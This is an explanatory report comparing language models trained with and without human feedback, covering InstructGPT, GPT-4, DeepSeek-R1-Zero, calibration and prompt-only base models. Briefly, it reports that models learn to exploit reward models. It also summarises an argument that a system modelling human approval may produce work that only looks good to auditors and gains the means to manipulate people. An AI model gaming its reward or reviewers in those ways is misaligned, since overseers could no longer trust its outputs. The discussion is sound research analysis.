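# Capability and usability costs of language models trained without human feedback

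## What human feedback adds to training, and what it means to leave it out

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it in stages. In one of the later stages, people compare answers and mark which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of using those comparisons. Most of the public first saw its results when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and developers have since used some version of it to train most widely used assistants.

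Two kinds of language model are trained without human feedback. Base models have only learned to predict text. A few reasoning models, of which DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best known, start as base models and then go through training in which a program checks each final answer and no person rates the output. Comparing these models with ordinary assistants is the most direct way to find out what human feedback adds.

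### The usual stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model works through a very large body of text, and at each position the training procedure adjusts its internal weights to make the token that came next a little more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and similar material, then on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and question answering, and then briefly on long documents. For the larger version, these stages took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model.

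The result is a base model, which has learned many facts but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When he typed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" into the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, also named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

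Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same training objective but trains the model on example answers laid out as conversations, counting only its predictions of the answer and not of the user's question. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors for the first step in turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, whose recipe became standard. SFT datasets have grown since then. Lambert puts the one for Tülu 3 at about a million examples, most of which came from other language models.

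Preference training uses comparisons between answers. Unlike a single example answer, a comparison gives the model an answer to avoid as well as one to imitate. In the classic version, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then shifts the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A later method, direct preference optimization, still needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it trains the assistant on them directly, without a separate reward model.

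Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest of the common stages. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a method that keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a checking program. It suits tasks such as maths problems, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one. In a year-end review quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote that RLVR had become the "de facto new major stage" of training during 2025.

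In Lambert's rough division of the work, SFT teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference training shapes style and tastes that are hard to write down, and it improves capability to a smaller degree. RLVR raises scores on tasks where a program can check the result. Developers can also leave stages out. From one base model, Ettinger and colleagues made Olmo 3 Think, which went through SFT, preference training and then RLVR, and Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which got only RLVR.

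### What a reward model learns from one comparison

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. Give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ is then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

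Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One answer is warm and suggests a single practice run; the other briskly tells them to stop overthinking it. A labeller picks the warm one. If the reward model scores the warm answer 1.2 and the brisk one 0.4, the gap is 0.8, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeller had picked the brisk answer, the same scores would have given that choice a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Training pushes on the score gap with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second,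 so the push is stronger when the model gave the labeller's choice a lower probability.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A high score therefore means "better than the alternatives people saw", not good by any absolute standard. The only evidence in the loss is which answer the labeller chose, so if labellers prefer confident errors, the reward model learns to score those errors higher.

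Human preference labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons for each prompt. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other labellers.

Reinforcement learning then uses the score. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the model it started as, the objective is

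$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalised. Without a penalty of this kind, the model tends to drift towards text that scores well but reads badly. RLVR replaces $r(x,y)$ with a check $v(x,y)$. For maths problems, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a check that returned 1 when the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. They did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because, in their experience, the model being trained learns to exploit them over long training runs.

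### Where human judgment gets in

Swapping $r$ for $v$ closes one door to human judgment. There are at least six.

People wrote most of the pretraining text, and it is full of their judgments, including reviews, arguments, advice and corrected homework. It also contains the output of AI assistants. Guo and colleagues report that some web pages in the training data of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model under R1-Zero, contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and they acknowledge that the base model may have learned from them. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the later part of their base-model training. A base model from 2025 may therefore have already trained on a fair amount of assistant output or instruction data, which makes it a less clean baseline than GPT-3 was in 2020.

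The second kind of human input is example answers. Contractors wrote them for InstructGPT. For DeepSeek-R1, the finished assistant that followed R1-Zero, annotators rewrote samples of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote many more in the same way, and people checked the output. The third kind is preference labels, which are what "human feedback" usually means. A fourth kind is safety labels, where each answer is labeled on its own instead of being compared with others. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe under guidelines set in advance.

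Even when no one rates a model's answers, people still choose the tasks, set the answer format, decide what counts as correct and write the checker. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human ratings of its answers. It left proofs out of the maths set because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is right, rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside set markers, and used only questions in Chinese or English.

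The sixth way human feedback can enter training is through an AI judge. A judge that has had preference training indirectly passes on its labellers' preferences. To train R1's reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers. It queried V3 four times per pair with the answers in shuffled order and kept 66,000 pairs on which the verdict was clear. No person labelled those pairs, but V3 had itself been through SFT and reinforcement learning, and it judged under written instructions that defined "helpful", "relevant" and "concise".

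| Entry point | GPT-3 (base model) | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | InstructGPT | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Example answers | no | no | yes | yes |
| Preference labels | no | no | yes | through an AI judge |
| Separate safety labels | no | no | no | yes |
| Choice of training tasks or checkers | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI judges | no | no | no | yes |

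Every column has an entry, so "without human feedback" means without example answers, preference labels, safety labels or AI judges, but not without human judgment. Even using a base model can reintroduce human feedback. To find a fair prompt for plain GPT-3, two members of Ouyang and colleagues' team each spent an hour writing candidates. The team then chose the prompt whose outputs scored highest with the reward model, so human feedback had, in effect, helped select the baseline's prompt.

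### Four things feedback might supply

The claim that a model "needs" human feedback could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

*Capability* is what a model can get right under the best known way of prompting and sampling it. The relevant tests use problems with checkable answers and give each model the prompt that suits it and perhaps several attempts. Base models usually do better with a few solved examples before the question, but Guo and colleagues found that such examples consistently made DeepSeek-R1 worse. A test that gives every model the same prompt will therefore understate some models' capability.

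*Usability* is how well a model does what an ordinary user asks, in a form the user can use, without special prompting. Researchers measure it on real requests, with people rating the answers or a program checking explicit constraints such as a length limit. Exam-style benchmarks cover little of what users ask for. In the customer requests that Ouyang and colleagues sampled, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, and classification and question answering only about 18%.

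*Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow and check what a model writes. The proper test is to measure whether readers find the mistakes in a text and how long they take. Simpler measures, such as the share of words in the expected language, can miss text that is impossible to follow. A chain of thought (the text a reasoning model writes before its answer) can also be legible without giving the model's real reasons.

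*Values*, the last of the four, covers what a model will refuse, assert or favour. Refusal rates, truthfulness tests and opinion questions all bear on it, but none has a neutral set of correct answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves. They also made value judgments when they had labellers put helpfulness first while producing training data, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

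A labeller may prefer an answer because it is correct, because it is short, because its steps are clear, or because it declines to help with something harmful. The preference label doesn't record which of these reasons mattered, so a high win rate in human comparisons shows that preference training made a change people like, but doesn't identify the change.

Much of the argument over RLHF is about whether it adds capability. *LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capability in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use. Lambert thinks this is wrong. He points to base models that learn long chains of thought through reinforcement learning on maths problems and then do better on a range of reasoning tests. He also cites a small model from the Allen Institute whose benchmark average rose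 from 35 to 48 when the institute changed little beyond the later stages of training. These are good reasons to reject the hypothesis as a claim about everything that happens after pretraining. They are weaker evidence about human feedback, since the maths example uses a checker and no preference labels, and the rise from 35 to 48 came from several changes made together. Later training may add a lot of capability while human preferences supply very little of it, and models trained without preferences can help test this.

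### Why the question reaches beyond product design

A company training a language model wants to know whether human feedback is worth paying labellers for. Some researchers have asked about leaving it out because they worry about far more powerful systems. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the field should put more effort into AI that works without models of human beings. By a human model they meant any learned model of what people want, approve of or think. A reward model is an especially clear example.

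Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. Suppose a powerful AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and the design looks excellent to reviewers. If the system knows about transit and little about reviewers, the design's appearance is decent evidence of its quality. The evidence is weaker if the system has learned what reviewers approve of, because a bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who has studied past exam papers instead of the subject. The student's mark is still some evidence of what they know, but the higher the mark, the weaker that evidence becomes.

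They also worry about bugs. An error in a system that pursues an abstract puzzle is likely to do less harm than an error in one that represents human preferences in detail. In the extreme case, a flipped sign would make the second system work against those preferences. Good models of people are also most of what a system would need to manipulate people.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their case for avoiding human models as decisive, and they concede several drawbacks. Human preferences are the most direct source of information about what behaviour is useful. Without them, someone has to turn each vague wish into an exact task that makes no reference to people, and Kumar and Garrabrant doubt that anyone yet knows how to automate that. Modelling people may also be the best way to achieve high performance on many tasks. Finally, people who supervise a system's reasoning teach it about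 people as they do so, so a developer who wants to keep human models out may have to give up that supervision.

Base models and R1-Zero are at best a partial test of this proposal. A model that predicts human writing has to model the people who wrote it, at least well enough to guess what they would say next, and Kumar and Garrabrant say that training on human text and video is more likely to produce models of humans than training in an artificial world. RLVR without preference training removes the reward for approval. This should help somewhat with the problem raised in the audit argument, since a checker that only compares final answers gives the model no direct reason to make its reasoning look good. (Developers still read the outputs and change the training when they dislike them, which puts a weaker pressure on the model to win approval. Kumar and Garrabrant also discuss this.) Removing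 that reward does very little to prevent manipulation, because the model keeps everything it learned about people from its pretraining text.

Any loss of usability in R1-Zero or a base model comes from omitting human feedback. A system with no human models would also have to be trained without human text, the source of most of the knowledge in today's language models, so it would lose more, probably much more.

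## GPT-3 and GPT-4 before and after human feedback

OpenAI has published two comparisons of a pretrained model with and without human feedback. The first, from 2022, compares GPT-3 with InstructGPT, mainly by asking people which answers they prefer. The second, from 2023, compares two versions of GPT-4, mainly on multiple-choice exams. Together, they suggest that feedback makes a model much easier to use but hardly more capable. This is roughly right for these two models, but the evidence is weaker than the headline numbers make it look.

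### How OpenAI trained and tested InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired their labelers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff. Of the 19 labelers who later answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis (22% each), followed by Americans (17%).

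Training followed the three steps of the classic recipe: fine-tuning on example answers, a reward model trained on rankings (here for about 33,000 prompts), and reinforcement learning. The last step used an algorithm called PPO and about 31,000 customer prompts, with no new labels. For the largest model, the first and last steps together used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into pretraining GPT-3. (That leaves out the labelers' wages and the training of the reward model.)

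The team made InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For the main test, the team used prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Labelers compared the models' answers, rated each from 1 to 7, and marked faults such as ignoring a length limit or inventing a fact.

### Which answers people preferred

At the largest model size, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answer to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. When GPT-3 got a few-shot prompt, meaning some worked examples placed before the user's request, InstructGPT's share fell to 71%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section, an 85% win rate corresponds to a score gap of log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, and a 71% win rate to a gap of 0.90. So a well-chosen prompt closed roughly half of the gap without any change to the model.

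Both figures combine the effect of example answers with the effect of preference labels. The SFT model was trained on the example answers alone. InstructGPT beat it about 73% of the time, so the preference labels added something that the example answers had not. The win rates don't fit exactly on one scale, because Ouyang and colleagues rank the SFT model above few-shot GPT-3 even though InstructGPT beat both by almost the same margin.

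The kind of example answers used in fine-tuning also mattered. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Fine-tuning on instructions was not enough to match InstructGPT when the instructions looked little like customers' requests.

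In the best-known result, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though the smaller model was worse at some tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a story, the small InstructGPT scored 56% with worked examples and the large GPT-3 scored 79%. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a larger gap on a task that required removing offensive words from a sentence. InstructGPT scored 2.5% at about 1.3 billion parameters, while GPT-3 scored 38.5% at 175 billion. InstructGPT at 175 billion scored 35.6%, which is within the noise of GPT-3's score, so success on this task depended on size and barely at all on feedback.

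The large GPT-3 often did not attempt the task it was given. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, though a user who got the four options could not have known this.

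### Invented facts and toxic text

Some customer tasks, such as summarising a document, require an answer that uses only the supplied text. Labelers found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's answers to these tasks and 21% of InstructGPT's.

InstructGPT also did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues used trained classifiers to score whether answers were both true and informative. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 met both conditions 25% of the time, the SFT model 27%, and InstructGPT 69%, so nearly all of the gain came with preference training. But when the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, InstructGPT's score fell to 32%, partly because it declined to answer so often.

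The toxicity results are weaker. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equal. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT was clearly worse, with an average toxicity score of 0.40 compared with GPT-3's 0.29. InstructGPT also showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. The simplest explanation is that feedback taught the model to follow instructions, whether polite or offensive, as one would expect from training data that prioritized helpfulness.

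### The alignment tax

After preference training, the first versions of InstructGPT also scored lower than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues called this drop an "alignment tax" and worried that a large one would give developers a reason to prefer models without such training.

Their remedy was to keep doing some pretraining during reinforcement learning. To the objective in the previous section they added a third term:

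$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big].$$

The new term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Preference training alone | With pretraining mixed in |
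|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (story continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (does one statement follow from another?) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the losses, and labelers liked the resulting answers about as much as before. The team also tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, raising $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value on the smallest model. The reward fell sharply, and the benchmark scores still did not fully recover. This is probably because the penalty only covers the model's behaviour on the prompts used for reinforcement learning, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts never exercise.

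The tax was also larger without worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the repaired InstructGPT scored 15.2. Some of that gap may come from the format of the answers. DROP scores an answer by its overlap with a short reference, so a correct answer in a full sentence loses marks. Adding worked examples shrank the gap from 12 points to 2, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

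*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of how models forget during training, still lists the tax as a failure of preference training and credits InstructGPT with the early remedy.

### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's base model and RLHF-trained version using the multiple-choice parts of 28 tests written for people, including university entrance exams, school subject exams, maths competitions and sommelier certificates. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining.

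Scores on individual tests changed more than the averages did. RLHF raised the score on 13 tests and lowered it on 15. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Much of this may be chance. The AMC 12 maths competition has only 25 questions, so its rise from 20% to 32% amounts to three more correct answers. OpenAI gives no error bars for these scores, so it is hard to say whether RLHF really helped with some subjects and hurt with others.

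"RLHF" is also a slightly imprecise name for GPT-4's later training, which included extra rewards from GPT-4 itself. It classified answers to safety-related prompts under rules that people had written. The comparison is therefore between a base model and a model that went through all of the later training.

### Whether feedback adds only usability

The choice of raters weakens the preference results. Most of the people who judged InstructGPT had also supplied its training data, and they followed instructions from the researchers who built it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. But both groups came from the same two companies, so the check mostly rules out that the model had learned the quirks of particular individuals, and is weaker evidence of what other users would prefer. The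 team also worried that prompts written for an early InstructGPT might put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so it repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got nearly the same results.

Other users probably wouldn't prefer plain GPT-3 either, given failures as bad as the frog story. The exact figure of 85% is less reliable. A prompt could close half of the gap, so a skilled user could have had that part of the usability without any feedback. The next section covers how far prompting can take a base model.

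The exam results have a different weakness, because multiple-choice exams require very little usability. OpenAI gave both versions of GPT-4 a prompt with several solved questions, each with an explanation and a final letter. The base model only had to continue the pattern, without working out what a user wanted, choosing a format or deciding when to stop. This is a fair test of knowledge, so the equal averages are good evidence that RLHF neither added nor removed much of it. They can't show whether RLHF helps on long tasks where a correct answer depends partly on following the instructions. The exams also had essays and other free-response questions, but OpenAI left them out of this comparison because its prompts for them were plain instructions, which probably favoured the RLHF version.

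Truthfulness is hard to classify as purely a matter of capability or usability. GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, even with worked examples, but it improved greatly after RLHF. The base model may already have had the correct answers but tended to repeat popular errors because its training text repeats them. In that case, RLHF changed which answer the model gave, and a better prompt might have done the same. The published tests cover too few prompts to show whether this explanation is right. OpenAI also did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

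So the inference holds for knowledge that multiple-choice questions can test, and for the kind of feedback OpenAI used in 2022 and 2023. It doesn't extend to all training after pretraining, because reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, covered in a later section, produced much larger gains in reasoning.

### Calibration before and after post-training

An exam score also doesn't measure whether a model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right.

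Take two imaginary models that each answer 100 questions and get 74 right. Model A gives 60 of its answers a probability of 90%, and 54 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a probability of 50%, and 20 are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly in both groups. Model B gives 80 answers a probability of 95%, but only 64 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 20 a probability of 60%, and 10 are right. A common measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighting each group $b$ by its share of the questions:

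$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

Model A's error is 0, and model B's is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14. Suppose a user double-checks every answer with a confidence below 90% and accepts the rest. The user accepts 6 wrong answers from model A and 16 from model B, although the two models have the same exam score.

OpenAI ran this kind of test on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, using the probability GPT-4 assigned to each of the letters A to D. The base model was highly calibrated, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training (everything that follows pretraining).

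Suppose that on questions of a certain type, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Pretraining penalises the model by −log of the probability it gave to the text that came next. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, its average penalty is −0.7 log $p$ − 0.3 log(1 − $p$), which is smallest when $p$ is 0.7, so pretraining pushes probabilities towards the true frequencies. A reward for right answers favours always picking A, because that is right in 70% of cases, while picking A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right in only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

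The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this effect but does not remove it. The best possible solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta$ = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, a reward advantage of 0.04 for answer A would turn 70/30 into roughly 95/5. Real training stops short of that optimum, and OpenAI has not said that this happened to GPT-4. But a model can keep the same favourite answers in this way, and so the same exam score, while its probabilities become much too extreme. The same arithmetic applies when the reward comes from a checking program.

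Cautious wording is a separate matter, because a model can hedge in its text and still give its wrong answers far too much probability. InstructGPT hedged a great deal. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. They suspect it hedged so much because they had told labelers to reward humility.

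Later research supports OpenAI's finding. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, measuring confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its exact words. Base models were well calibrated even at the smallest sizes, and post-training could break this calibration. But base models were also poorly calibrated, and usually underconfident, when they reasoned step by step through maths problems. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 by rewording the same questions. The base model was well calibrated on each wording considered separately, while the chat model's answers depended more on the wording.

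Newer papers examine which part of post-training harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested assistants only in chat format, so the format itself might have been responsible. The format does seem to contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that assistants are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it comes from the user. It also blames benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training a model for high scores trains it to guess.

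Training on human preferences may not be the main cause of the calibration loss. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a related skill, choosing at random according to a given set of probabilities. For OLMo 2, the distance between the model's outputs and the target probabilities (0 is a perfect match) was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after RLVR. SFT increased the distance almost as much as preference training did. The gap also appeared in a Mistral model whose published recipe has SFT and no RLHF. This evidence is indirect, because choosing at random is a different skill from judging one's own accuracy, but it suggests that a developer who dropped only the human preference labels would still lose some of the base model's calibration.

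Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that needs no human labels. The model generates several chains of thought for each prompt, and the method ranks them by the model's confidence in its answers, then uses these preferences to train the model with reinforcement learning. On maths and multiple-choice tests, this improved calibration without reducing accuracy, and initially poorly calibrated models improved substantially in both calibration and accuracy.

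## Base models used with prompts alone

A few worked examples in the prompt closed about half of the preference gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Other researchers have since tried to close the rest by changing only the text before the request, without changing the base model's weights.

A base model given only the line "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?" may well continue with more questions, such as "How do I get grass stains out of jeans? How do I get coffee out of a carpet?" This is a good continuation by the standards of pretraining, because many web pages list questions without answering them and the line looks like an item from such a list.

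Now suppose the prompt starts with three short exchanges, each labelled "Question" and "Answer", about how long to boil an egg, how many kilometres there are in a mile, and what to write in a thank-you note. The wine question comes fourth, followed by the label "Answer" and a blank. To use invented numbers, say the wine question appears in bare lists twice as often as on question-and-answer pages, but a bare list is 200 times less likely to have three answered questions just before it. The odds then go from 2 to 1 in favour of a list to 100 to 1 in favour of an answer. The model will probably suggest something sensible about salt and cold water. It may then write and answer a fifth question, so the developer's program has to cut the output off at the next "Question" label.

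Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, report that an unprompted base model usually fails by repeating the question, inventing extra questions, adding background without answering, or answering in a form that people find unhelpful. A model that fails in these ways may still be able to produce the answer.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If a page of text can turn a base model into a rough assistant, later training may do little more than that page does. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes this as the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" covers both SFT and preference training. If almost all of a model's ability comes from pretraining, a small set of examples should be enough to bring it out.

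They tested this by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. The questions were varied, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer to be at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% with GPT-4. The team also graded 50 of LIMA's answers and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt, including 25 they rated excellent.

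LIMA did worse in conversation, losing track of the request within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training set cut its failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues see this as more support for the hypothesis, since 30 examples seem too few to teach a model to converse from scratch.

These results are impressive for so little data, but two details weaken them as evidence about human feedback. The 65% includes ties and, more importantly, much of LIMA's training data had already passed through a kind of preference labelling. For the 400 Stack Exchange examples, the team took the top answer to each question and required a score of at least 10 from the site's voters. They picked the 150 stories by hand from Reddit's most upvoted posts. So more than half of the examples were texts that many people had already chosen over alternatives.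 LIMA shows that a developer can do without a reward model and reinforcement learning for many everyday requests, but the developer may still need human judgments of quality.

### How often tuning changes the next token

For more direct evidence, Lin and colleagues gave 1,000 questions to a tuned model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and recorded its answers. They then went through each answer one token at a time, giving the base version of Llama 2 the question and the answer so far, and noted where the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. At those rates, a 200-token answer would contain about 45 tokens that the base model did not rank first, including about 16 outside its top three.

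Predictions changed most for tokens that expressed style or caution, such as "However", "Thank", "Remember" and "cannot". Predictions for names, numbers and other facts mostly stayed the same. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. After an opening like "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could often finish the answer fluently by itself.

This is good evidence that the facts in these answers came from pretraining, but much weaker evidence that tuning does little. At every step the base model received the tuned model's text so far, including the tokens it would not have chosen itself. The count therefore measures how well a base model continues a good answer, not how often it would produce one. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, add a second objection by comparison with chess. A weak program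 may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but finding and improving the other 5% could be very hard.

For everyday requests, choosing which tokens to change seems fairly simple. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, cite a finding by Fei and colleagues that inserting a small share of a tuned model's tokens into a base model's output can bring it close to the tuned model's performance. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that a small set of stylistic tokens accounts for much of the gap between base and chat models, but argues that the abilities of reasoning models may not be so superficial.

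### What a fixed prompt achieves

Lin and colleagues used their findings to design URIAL, a fixed prompt for base models. It opens with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three questions with sample answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. A developer can store the model's computation on the 1,011-token prompt and reuse it for every request, so the prompt adds only modest computation.

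In tests of URIAL on 1,000 instructions, OpenAI's models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, safety and three other qualities. The base Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's chat version, which had been through RLHF. Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, and its official tuned version scored 4.44, but that version had only been through SFT, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of preference labels. For the weaker Llama 2 7B, the chat version scored 4.47, higher than the base model's 4.33 with URIAL.

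URIAL needs no new labels, but its prompt draws on models that were trained with them. Lin and colleagues adapted the opening description from the one Meta supplies for its chat model. They wrote the example answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary, and they suggest that ChatGPT tends to use lists because of the human feedback in its training. So the base model receives a summary of what labelers liked, in about 670 words. Writing such a prompt is easy now, but would have been harder before anyone had collected that feedback.

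The results also depended on the test. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried URIAL on more models with MT-Bench. Each question in this benchmark has a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | First answer: base with URIAL | First answer: tuned version | Follow-up: base with URIAL | Follow-up: tuned version |
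|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

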